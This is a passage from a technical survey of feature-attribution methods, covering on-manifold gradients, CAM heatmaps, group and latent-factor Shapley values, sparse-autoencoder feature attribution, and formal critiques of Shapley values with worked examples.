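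Changing the path alone does not satisfy the on-manifold requirement. In the two-copies example, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is also the geodesic. The model $ax_1+(1-a)x_2$ has gradient $(a,1-a)$ everywhere on it, so the credits are $a$ and $1-a$. These credits depend on $a$, even though models with different values of $a$ agree on all the data. The path stays on the manifold, but each partial derivative still includes part of the normal component, which cancels only in the sum of the credits. Anders and colleagues showed that an attacker can rewrite a model's normal derivatives, and doing so could still change the heatmap.

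Replacing the gradient with its tangent part at each point of the path would remove this ambiguity. The credits would then both be 1/2 for every $a$. They would still sum to the change in output, because a path on the manifold never moves in a normal direction. But the unused-feature axiom would fail, as it does for conditional Shapley values.

*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists two related methods. A Riemannian version defines Integrated Gradients for manifolds that need not sit inside a space of pixels. A "tangentially aligned" version keeps the straight path and chooses a baseline that makes the attribution tangent to the manifold. In the two-copies example with $a=0.8$, the baseline (0.75, 0) does this and gives each feature 0.2, but that baseline is an impossible input, and the credits sum to 0.4 instead of 1. For the model $x_1$, the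 second feature always gets zero, so a baseline works only if the first feature gets zero too.

### Randomised networks

None of these methods guarantees that a readable heatmap depends on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, and by training networks on randomly assigned labels. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change completely in both tests. According to Draelos and Carin's summary, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient still produced convincing heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation is a modified gradient that gives sharp outlines, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

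These results conflict with the ranking by tangent alignment. Input × Gradient had the highest tangent alignment on MNIST32 and CIFAR10, and people preferred it, but it failed the randomisation tests. The raw gradient had the lowest alignment and passed them. Multiplying the gradient by the image makes the heatmap easier to read but less dependent on the network.

Passing the tests shows only that a heatmap depends on the network, not that it describes the network correctly. Grad-CAM passed even though its averaging can leave out a feature map that the network uses.

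### Heatmaps that barely depend on the class

A heatmap for "terrier" should presumably differ from one for "poodle". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE*. For each correctly classified photograph, they computed heatmaps for the network's top two classes and measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each. They counted a method as sensitive to the class if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

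The test covered five established methods and a new one, CASE. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to positive gradients, and LayerCAM uses the positive gradients at each location. Ablation-CAM weights each map by how much the score falls when that map is removed, and Score-CAM weights each map by the score of the photograph masked with it. CASE takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it.

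| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Grad-CAM was class-sensitive on only one of the four networks, DenseNet. Its p-values for ResNet and VGG were close to 1, so the overlaps there must have been mostly above 50%. The DenseNet result also depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues had used a convolutional layer in which fewer than 20 maps are active for a typical class. When they switched to the last layer before the final averaging, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM all failed.

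Large overlap between the heatmaps for two classes can be accurate, though Williamson and colleagues regard it as a failure of the explanation. In an ordinary ResNet, a Grad-CAM heatmap computed from the feature maps just before the final averaging is an exact breakdown of the class score by location, except that it hides negative values. If two such heatmaps largely overlap, the same locations supply most of both scores. This is expected for similar breeds of dog, because most of what makes an image look like a terrier also makes it look like a poodle.

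The heatmap then shows which regions contributed to one class's score, but the user probably wants to know why the network chose that class over another. Suppose a dog's body contributes 10 points to "terrier" and 9 to "poodle", while its ears contribute 2 and 0. Both heatmaps are brightest on the body, but the terrier wins by 3 points, 2 from the ears and 1 from the body. To explain the choice, one can apply the method to the difference between the two scores, as the recent Finer-CAM does.

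CASE also removes shared evidence, so its success in the test follows partly from its design. Its values don't sum to the difference between two scores, because it removes a direction from the gradient rather than subtracting one class from another. Covering CASE's brightest pixels lowered the networks' confidence about as much as covering Grad-CAM's.

### Class activation methods in 2026

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that propose or analyse heatmaps of this kind. They warn against confusing faithfulness with localisation, because a heatmap can cover the object while the model relies on the background. They also found that papers use different layers, thresholds, image sizes and tests, so their reported scores often aren't comparable.

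The review gives another reason why Grad-CAM can be unfaithful, which is that a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, and this can be zero even where a map matters a lot. If the score rises with an activation $A$ up to 1 and then stays level, the gradient at $A=3$ is zero and the map contributes nothing to the heatmap, even though removing it would eliminate the whole score. Integrated Grad-CAM reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path, which requires a baseline. LIFT-CAM and ShapleyCAM treat each activation map as a player and approximate its Shapley value, so they again need a rule for what the network outputs when a map is missing.

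Vision transformers have no convolutional maps for Grad-CAM to weight, because they cut an image into patches and pass information between them using a mechanism called attention. Eshghi and colleagues caution that a patch can receive much attention without affecting the final decision, so a picture of the attention weights doesn't by itself explain that decision. Some newer methods sharpen their heatmaps with a second network trained to outline objects. The sharp edges then come partly from the second network, and they can make a heatmap easier to read even when the classifier relied on something else.

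## Crediting groups, latent factors or internal features

An explanation doesn't have to assign credit to individual pixels or table columns. The impossibility proof for the two copies applies only to separate credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$. An explanation that credits the pair as a whole, or the score that both columns record, can satisfy efficiency, the unused-feature axiom and the on-manifold requirement together. But someone has to choose which units to credit, and the data often don't determine that choice.

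### Groups as players

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply Shapley's formula to groups of features. A group joins a coalition with all its features at once, and a coalition's value is the average output given every feature in its groups. In the two-copies example, the pair is the only player, and its credit is

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\varnothing)=f(1,1)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

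Both terms use only inputs on the diagonal, so the credit is 1/2 for the models $x_1$ and $3x_1-2x_2$, and for the model that returns a million whenever $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. The marginal and conditional rules both give this value.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that with several groups, this agreement requires the groups to be independent of each other. When groups are independent, as with independent single features, combining whole groups from different records gives an input that can occur, so models that agree on the data get the same credits.

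Grouping works almost as well for near copies as for exact ones. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same quantity with a little separate noise, $x_3$ is independent of both, and all have mean zero. The models are $(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3$. For an input with $x_1=1.02$ and $x_2=0.98$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 doubles the marginal credit of $x_1$ from 1.02 to 2.04 but raises the pair's credit only from 2.00 to 2.04.

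An alternative is to compute credits for single features and add them up afterwards, as Aas and colleagues proposed. Jullum and colleagues prove that this gives the same result if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions that each use one group. The earlier example with ten copies of a credit score met both conditions. Suppose instead that the model multiplies the score by an independent feature $z$, that both are uniform on [0, 1], and that both equal 1 for this applicant. The output is 1 and the average is 1/4. With the copies as one player, the score and $z$ each get 0.375, however many copies there are. Adding up conditional credits gives a different answer:

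| Copies of the score | Credit to $z$ | Sum of the copies' credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.477 | 0.273 |

This happens because $z$ adds 1/4 if it comes before all ten copies, which is rare, and 1/2 otherwise. So when features interact, adding up the copies' credits only partly undoes the effect of duplicating a column.

### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by type or by dependence. They say there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can help.

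In one example with 10,302 car insurance records, a random forest uses 23 features to predict whether a customer will make a claim. The features are grouped by type into personal information, track record and car information. For a 37-year-old father with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, the track record raised the predicted probability considerably, which most customers would understand. But income, which is in the personal information group, probably varies with the car's value, which is in the car information group. The marginal and conditional rules can therefore disagree about the groups, just as they do about single features.

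Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by dependence. They start with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merge the two most dependent groups until the remaining dependence falls below a chosen threshold. They measure dependence with the maximal information coefficient. To compute it for two features, one lays many grids over their scatter plot, measures how much knowing a point's column reduces uncertainty about its row in each grid, scales the results to lie between 0 and 1, and takes the highest.

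One test of the method used seven artificial features. Four came from one variable (the variable itself, its square, its sine and half its value), two were the coordinates of a point on a noisy circle, and one was independent of the rest. The method recovered these three groups. Clustering by correlation grouped only the variable and half its value, because correlation misses most curved relationships.

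Both measures compare features two at a time, so they can miss dependence among three. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair coin flips and $x_3$ is 1 exactly when they differ, every pair is independent, but any two determine the third. A pairwise method would leave all three in separate groups.

Photographs are harder to group because neighbouring pixels depend on each other across the whole picture. The only group that is independent of everything else may therefore be the entire image, and its credit is just the output minus the reference value. The patches that practitioners use with Kernel SHAP also depend on each other.

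### What a group hides

In the insurance example, the "personal information" group contains gender, marital status, income and distance to work. A customer who suspects that gender affected the prediction can't tell from the group's credit. Miroshnikov and colleagues note that United States rules require lenders to notify rejected credit applicants and explain which attributes contributed. A group found by clustering may have no name that an applicant would recognise.

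Jullum and colleagues accept that grouping features can hide what each one contributes, but think the benefits outweigh this drawback when there are many. Putting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms in Shapley's formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

Owen values, one of the methods in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), divide credit within groups as well as between them. They average only over orders in which the members of a group join one directly after another, so the members' credits add up to the group's. In the multiplication example with two copies, the conditional rule gives each copy 3/16, and their total stays at 3/8. Under the marginal rule, the copy that the model uses gets 3/8 and the other gets 0. The group's total no longer depends on the model's behaviour off the data, but the division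 within the group still does.

### Latent factors as players

Instead of grouping pixels, one can credit the factors that produced them, such as a person's age or the position of an object. de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, do this with an autoencoder. Its encoder gives an image $x$ the latent factors $z(x)$, and $\tilde x$ is its decoder. The coalition's value is

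$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[f\big(\tilde x(z_S(x),\,z_{\bar S}(x'))\big)\Big].$$

This applies the marginal rule to factors instead of pixels. The factors outside $S$ come from a random image $x'$, and the classifier runs on the decoded mixture. Frye and colleagues used an autoencoder for conditional values, but it only filled in missing pixels, so the pixels still received the credit.

If the factors are independent and the decoder produces only images that can occur, every mixture is a possible image. Two classifiers that agree on those images then get the same credits, and a factor that doesn't affect the output gets none. The credits add up to the output for the reconstructed image minus the average output. Efficiency therefore holds exactly for the original image only if the classifier gives the original and the reconstruction the same score.

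De Mijolla and colleagues checked the method on dSprites, a dataset of artificial images of white figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The "model" was a rule that counted white pixels in the top half of the image. Averaged over the dataset, vertical position and size got most of the credit, and the other three factors got little. The right answer follows from the rule, so this is good evidence that the method works when the latent factors match the real ones.

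A second rule detected whether a handwritten digit had a closed hole. The factor for the digit's identity got the most credit, which makes sense because a 0 or an 8 nearly always has a hole. But the learned factors mixed stroke thickness with hole size, and de Mijolla and colleagues warn that an explanation is only as good as its latent factors.

They also trained a network to predict which celebrities in a set of photographs had the label "attractive". To credit labelled attributes such as age, glasses and hair colour, they used an image-editing network that could change them. Gender had the largest influence, which a heatmap over pixels could hardly have shown. Women in the data were more than twice as likely as men to have the label. They confirmed that changing single attributes changed the predictions as the credits implied, but the edited photographs came from the same editing network,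 so the check would share its errors.

*Latent SHAP* (2022) needs no decoder, only a one-way function from the model's inputs to features that people understand. It models the statistical relationship between the two. This is useful when a program can estimate someone's age from a photograph but can't redraw the person at another age.

### Rotating the factors

Latent coordinates remove the directions that leave the manifold, but there are many ways to draw coordinates on the manifold itself. Suppose two independent standard normal factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ generate the images, the model's output is $f=z_1$, and we want to explain the point (1, 0). The credits are 1 and 0. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

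$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad f=\frac{u_1+u_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The same point has the coordinates $u_1=u_2=1/\sqrt2$, and each new factor gets a credit of $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}=\tfrac12$. Rotating by an angle $\theta$ gives credits of $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$, so the 1 unit of output can be divided in any proportion.

No set of images can be used to tell which axes are right. The density of two independent standard normal factors depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal factors, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. Each set of credits satisfies the Shapley axioms in its own coordinates, and the marginal and conditional rules agree in both.

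In the dSprites experiment, de Mijolla and colleagues had to rotate the learned factors so that two of them lined up with horizontal and vertical position. Otherwise, two factors would have shared the credit for vertical position. They could do this because they knew what the factors should be.

A theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) shows that, for any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many other generative models produce the same data from factors that mix the original ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that changing any one original factor changes all the factors of the alternative model. One can construct such a model by stretching the scale of each factor until it is normally distributed, rotating the factors together, and then reversing the stretch.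 According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the theorem covers only independent factors, though a similar result probably holds for dependent ones.

The theorem allows any decoder, but narrower assumptions can determine the axes. Two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are not independent because one can be extreme only when the other is near zero. More generally, if the decoder is linear and at most one of the independent factors is normally distributed, looking for independent coordinates recovers the original factors, apart from their order, sign and scale. Independent component analysis relies on this. The guarantee does not hold for a flexible neural decoder, because it can absorb the nonlinear stretching that makes mixed coordinates independent. Real data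 may still favour some solutions, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, and a training method may tend to find the right factors in practice.

Labels can also determine which factors to credit, as they did for the celebrity photographs. The credits then refer to whichever attributes someone chose to label. If those attributes depend on each other, one must again choose between the marginal and conditional rules.

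Converting the credits back into a heatmap doesn't remove the dependence on coordinates. In *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compute Shapley values for the latent variables of an image generator. They multiply each variable's credit by the rate at which each pixel changes with that variable, add up the results for each pixel, and blend them with ordinary pixel credits. Suppose $z_1$ adds a pattern $g_1$ to the image and $z_2$ adds a pattern $g_2$. For $f=z_1$ at the point (1, 1), the latent part of the heatmap is proportional to $g_1$. In the rotated coordinates, $u_1$ gets all the credit, so the latent part is proportional to $g_1+g_2$, even though the model ignores $z_2$.

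Hu and colleagues' tests on radar images are weak evidence for their method. People rated its heatmaps 5.95 out of 10, against 5.70 for ordinary Shapley values. They also claim that it has the lowest infidelity, a measure of how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input, but Grad-CAM's infidelity is lower in their own results.

### Features inside a language model

Credit can also be assigned to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. These directions are the features, and ideally they correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers often choose features by how closely their activity tracks some behaviour, then intervene on them, for instance by setting one to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*,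 examine whether how closely a feature tracks a behaviour can predict the effect of intervening on it.

Let $H$ be the model's activation on a random prompt, $F(H)$ the log-probability of the answer on a standardised scale, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention adds to the activation. Guo and colleagues define the intervention's attribution as its average first-order effect,

$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big].$$

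Their Proposition 1 assumes that $F$ is smooth and that, if some function is a possible candidate for $F$, so is that function plus any affine function. Let $V$ contain all combinations of differences between activations that can occur. Take a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and an activation $x_1$ that can occur, and define

$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_1).$$

The extra term works like the constraints added to a linear model on a flat manifold. It is zero for every activation that can occur, but it changes the gradient, here by $\zeta$, so the attribution changes by $\bar u\cdot\zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If $\bar u$ lies even partly outside $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to give the attribution any value, positive or negative. Correlations, statistical tests and linear probes computed from natural prompts then cannot determine even its sign.

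One of their examples is another form of the two-copies example, with activation $(X,X)$ and the second coordinate as the output. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, which suggests that raising that coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1, but doing so actually leaves the output unchanged.

The proposition extends the argument of Anders and colleagues from gradients to interventions, but this version covers only flat supports. If activations lay on the unit circle in a plane, $V$ would be the whole plane, so the proposition would leave nothing undetermined within it. Yet one could still add a multiple of $x_1^2+x_2^2-1$ to the model's function, which would change the gradient on the circle without changing the function's values there. In the experiments, each set of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so their differences spanned at most ten dimensions,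 and almost all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the activations of all possible prompts are low-dimensional.

For a particular language model, $F$ is known, so computing its gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared such gradients with linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. For SAE features chosen by an importance score, the median attribution was only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's coefficient. When setting a single feature to zero changed the output, the gradient had predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe's score is low partly because it read only the last position in the prompt, where many of the features were never active, and Guo and colleagues counted the resulting predictions of zero as wrong.

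Gradients also become less accurate as steering steps get larger. They predicted the effects of small steps almost exactly, and usually gave the right direction for steps as large as a feature's highest observed activity. At five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half.

These results support the off-manifold view when the goal is to steer a model. Steering pushes the model to activations that natural prompts may never produce, so the user needs to know how it behaves there. A gradient or a trial intervention measures that behaviour, but not which features matter on ordinary prompts.

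### Counting the directions that data leave free

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) gives a reason, based on network outputs, not to judge how serious the ambiguity is by counting normal directions. A network that predicts an angle usually emits two numbers, and a fixed decoder keeps only the direction they point in. Doubling both numbers doesn't change the angle, so the decoder discards one dimension for each one it retains. The ratio of discarded to retained dimensions is 1/2 for a direction in space and 1/3 for a rotation written as four numbers. The same rotation written as six numbers has a ratio of 1, and Bin Zaqy and Bent call the ratio a property of the parameterisation.

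Ordinary heatmaps explain the raw numbers, so they can credit pixels that affect only the vector's length, which is discarded. In an artificial test, one half of each image determined the vector's direction in space and the other half determined only its length. Grad-CAM put 72% of its credit on the half that couldn't affect the prediction. Differentiating through the decoder reduced that share to less than 0.1%. But when one network processed both halves together, the difference between the two methods nearly vanished.

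On real images, they deleted pixels in order of credit and measured how much the prediction changed, averaged over several amounts of deletion. A larger change means the heatmap gave high credit to pixels that matter.

| Prediction | Discarded per retained dimension | Grad-CAM on summed raw outputs | Grad-CAM through the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day, as an angle | 1 | | better on two of four networks |
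| Gaze direction | 1/2 | 8.0° | 9.1° |
| Object rotation, four numbers | 1/3 | 47.8° | 56.6° |
| Object rotation, six numbers | 1 | 48.9° | 63.0° |

The improvement doesn't follow the ratio. The networks for gaze and for rotations written as four numbers already fixed the length of their output, so there was no discarded length to remove. Their improvement came from tracking every direction the prediction could move in, while a sum of the raw outputs tracks only one.

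The number of normal directions on the input side also depends on how the data is stored. Doubling the width and height of an ImageNet photograph by repeating every pixel adds 451,584 normal directions but no information. Latent coordinates have no normal directions, yet rotating them still changes the credits from 1 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2.

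## The case against Shapley values as explanations

Most of the methods in the previous sections keep Shapley's formula and change the value function or the players. Some critics think the formula gives poor explanations whichever value function it uses. Nearly all of their examples use independent features or a single feature. In those cases the marginal and conditional rules give the same credits, so choosing between them doesn't answer the criticism. Only one result below, about a grid of cells crossed by a diagonal, requires data on a manifold.

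### Additivity and products

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to the additivity axiom because the sum of two games has no clear meaning when the task is to explain one model. They quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient" but less innocuous than the others.

Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving nothing to unused features and dividing the total equally among the rest. For the model $10x_1+0.1x_2$ with independent features, each uniform on [0, 1], the Shapley values at the point (1, 1) are 5 and 0.05, while the equal split gives each feature 2.525. The equal split satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the unused-feature axiom, but it is useless as an explanation of a linear model. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed for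 sensible credits here, but they object that it doesn't produce sensible credits for models that are not sums.

Their example is the product $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ of independent features with mean zero. If any factor is missing, the average output is zero, so only the full coalition has a nonzero value and each feature gets $f(x)/n$. With $x_1=100$ and $x_2=0.01$, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. But raising $x_1$ by 1 would add 0.01 to the output, while raising $x_2$ by 1 would add 100. So for a product, Shapley's formula gives the same equal split that was useless for the linear model.

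The equal credits are defensible because replacing either factor with its mean removes the whole output, so in that sense neither contributed more than the other. Shapley values can also be derived without additivity. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof instead requires that a feature's credit not fall when its contributions rise, which involves no sums of games. These replies answer the charge that the axiom is arbitrary, but they don't help someone who wants to know which factor to change.

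Kumar and colleagues also object to both value functions. The marginal one evaluates the model on feature combinations unlike the data, and the conditional one assigns credits that depend on which redundant features are counted as players. Two fairness audits of the same function could therefore report different credits for a sensitive feature if only one audit included a duplicate of it. This objection requires dependent features, but the data need not lie on a manifold.

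### Contrasts and actions

According to Miller's survey of the social sciences, people explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen. For example, they ask why the bank rejected an applicant rather than accepting her. By efficiency, Shapley values explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than the average output. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no input for which the model produces that average. For example, if a model outputs only 0 or 1 and its average output is 0.63, no applicant receives the average.

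As a remedy, Merrick and Taly propose choosing which applicants serve as the reference. With one reference applicant, the credits explain the difference between two actual scores. This gives the user a proper contrast, but because it uses the single-baseline rule, it may still evaluate the model on impossible mixtures of the two applicants.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the averaging itself. Each term $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ is already a contrast between knowing feature $i$ and not knowing it, given the features in $S$. Shapley's formula averages over all of these contrasts, whereas people select the few they find meaningful. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle's wings grow long at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings require it but can develop with either mutation.

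We can compute what Shapley's formula gives, using a beetle with no mutations at an ordinary temperature as the baseline:

| Beetle | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mutations | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Only mutation 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

When a beetle has both mutations, the temperature triggers the long wings in every order where it doesn't come first, which is two-thirds of the orders. The formula therefore gives the temperature the most credit, as people do. When a beetle has only one mutation, the formula divides the credit equally, although people would still prefer to cite the temperature. The objection therefore holds only for beetles with one mutation.

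A rejected applicant may also want to know what to change. Kumar and colleagues use the one-feature model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x=1$ gets an output of 2, and the average output is 0, so the feature's credit is +2. That person might conclude from the positive credit that raising $x$ would raise the output, but 2 is already the maximum.

Choosing an accepted applicant as the baseline doesn't solve this problem. In the scoring model from the first section, an applicant with neither a job nor a home gets 40 points, and one with both gets 90. With the second applicant as the baseline, the first applicant's missing job gets a credit of −30. Getting a job would add only 20 points, because the other 10 depend on owning a home as well. A Shapley value averages a feature's effects across different settings of the other features, and the effect of changing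 that feature alone is only one of them.

Defenders can reply that attribution divides an existing difference and was never meant to recommend actions. Other tools search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and some consider only changes the applicant can make. The reply is fair, but users don't always respect the distinction. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. They also cite an evaluation by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

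### Features that guarantee a prediction

Another way to explain a prediction is to find features whose values guarantee it. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

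One can equivalently define relevance through changes to the prediction. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they vary while the others stay fixed. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed, either to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

Their example is a Boolean function with three features, each 0 or 1:

$$f=(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge x_3).$$

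This could be a loan rule under which the bank approves employed applicants with a clean payment record and unemployed applicants with a guarantor. Here $x_1$ is employment, $x_2$ is the clean record and $x_3$ is the guarantor. Suppose all eight combinations are equally common, so the features are independent.

An applicant with a job, a clean record and a guarantor, (1, 1, 1), is approved. The job and the clean record are enough for approval. The clean record and the guarantor are also enough, with or without a job. These are the two minimal sufficient sets, and together they include all three features, so all three are relevant. An applicant with a job and a guarantor but no clean record, (1, 0, 1), is rejected. The only minimal sufficient set is then the job and the missing clean record, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

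The Shapley values require the average output for each set of known features:

| Known features | Average output for (1, 1, 1) | Average output for (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Employment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Record | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Guarantor | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Employment, record | 1 | 0 |
| Employment, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Record, guarantor | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

For the approved applicant, employment adds nothing to the empty coalition, +1/4 once the record is known, −1/4 once the guarantor is known, and nothing once both are known. With Shapley's weights, its credit is

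$$\tfrac13\cdot0+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac13\cdot0=0.$$

For the rejected applicant, the guarantor adds 1/4 to the empty coalition and 1/4 once the record is known. It adds nothing to the other two coalitions. Its credit is

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18.$$

The same calculation for the other features gives these credits:

| Feature | Approved: relevant? | Approved: credit | Rejected: relevant? | Rejected: credit |
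|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | yes | 0 | yes | −0.25 |
| Record | yes | +0.375 | yes | −0.375 |
| Guarantor | yes | +0.125 | no | +0.125 |

Shapley values can give a relevant feature zero credit. They can also give an irrelevant feature the largest credit, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. Their function returns 1 if $x_4=1$ and exactly one of the first three features is 0, and returns 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the first three features guarantee an output of 0 whatever the value of $x_4$. Each of them gets −0.12, while the irrelevant $x_4$ gets +0.17.

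Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with faults such as crediting an irrelevant feature exist for arbitrarily many features. The proof gives little idea of how common these functions are. With five features, it guarantees that at least about 65,000 of the 4.3 billion Boolean functions credit an irrelevant feature for some input. Huang and Marques-Silva describe such bounds as fairly loose, and the actual number must be far larger, because even a simple "and" has this fault. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) likewise reports that local Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features.

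### Why relevance and credit come apart

An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value because the value measures average effects, whereas relevance depends on what guarantees the output. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a job and a clean record, and that all four combinations are equally common. It rejects someone with a clean record and no job. The missing job guarantees the rejection, so the record is irrelevant, yet the record's Shapley value is +1/8 and the job's is −3/8. The record's positive value is reasonable, since the bank approves half of all applicants with clean records and only a quarter of applicants overall.

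In the earlier example, employment gets zero credit because two effects of equal size cancel. This result is harder to defend, because a reader who sees a zero will probably conclude that employment played no part in the approval, and nothing in the list of credits shows otherwise.

Huang and Marques-Silva initially proposed measuring importance by listing all the minimal sufficient sets, which is difficult for complex models. Later proposals keep Shapley's formula and change the value function, among them *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva. A simple value function that removes both faults is

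$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, employment gets 1/6, the record 2/3 and the guarantor 1/6 for the approved applicant in the loan example. For the rejected applicant, employment and the record get 1/2 each and the guarantor gets 0. A feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel. A relevant feature completes a minimal sufficient set in at least one order, so its credit is positive.

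The drawback is that the credits always sum to 1, so they no longer account for a difference in the score or show whether a feature raised or lowered it. They are probably also harder to compute. Ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly for one class of Boolean circuits, but Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no fast algorithm for this class can produce credits that respect relevance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

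None of these examples needs a data manifold, but on a manifold the definition of relevance also becomes ambiguous. A binary version of the two-copies example shows this at the point (1, 1). Huang and Marques-Silva let features that are not fixed take any values, so only $x_1$ is relevant for the model $x_1$, and only $x_2$ for the model $x_2$. If we consider only combinations that can occur, fixing either copy guarantees the prediction, so both are relevant for both models. With the value function above, the credits of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the model $x_1$ are 1 and 0 under the first definition, and 1/2 each under the second. Replacing averages with guarantees therefore does not settle whether to explain the model on all inputs or only where data lie.

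### Guessing at local behaviour

An applicant whose income gets positive credit might infer that a higher income would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues gave one model for which this inference fails. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, the inference can be no better than a guess.

They treat the inference as a test between two hypotheses about what the output does when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and must decide whether to reject the first hypothesis, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both refer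 to the worst case over the models that fit the respective hypothesis. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. The theorem has these conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies efficiency. It is also linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the credit that its own function would get alone.
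- The feature can take every value in an interval wider than $x_j\pm\delta$, and the reference data sometimes fall in the part of this interval outside $x_j\pm\delta$.
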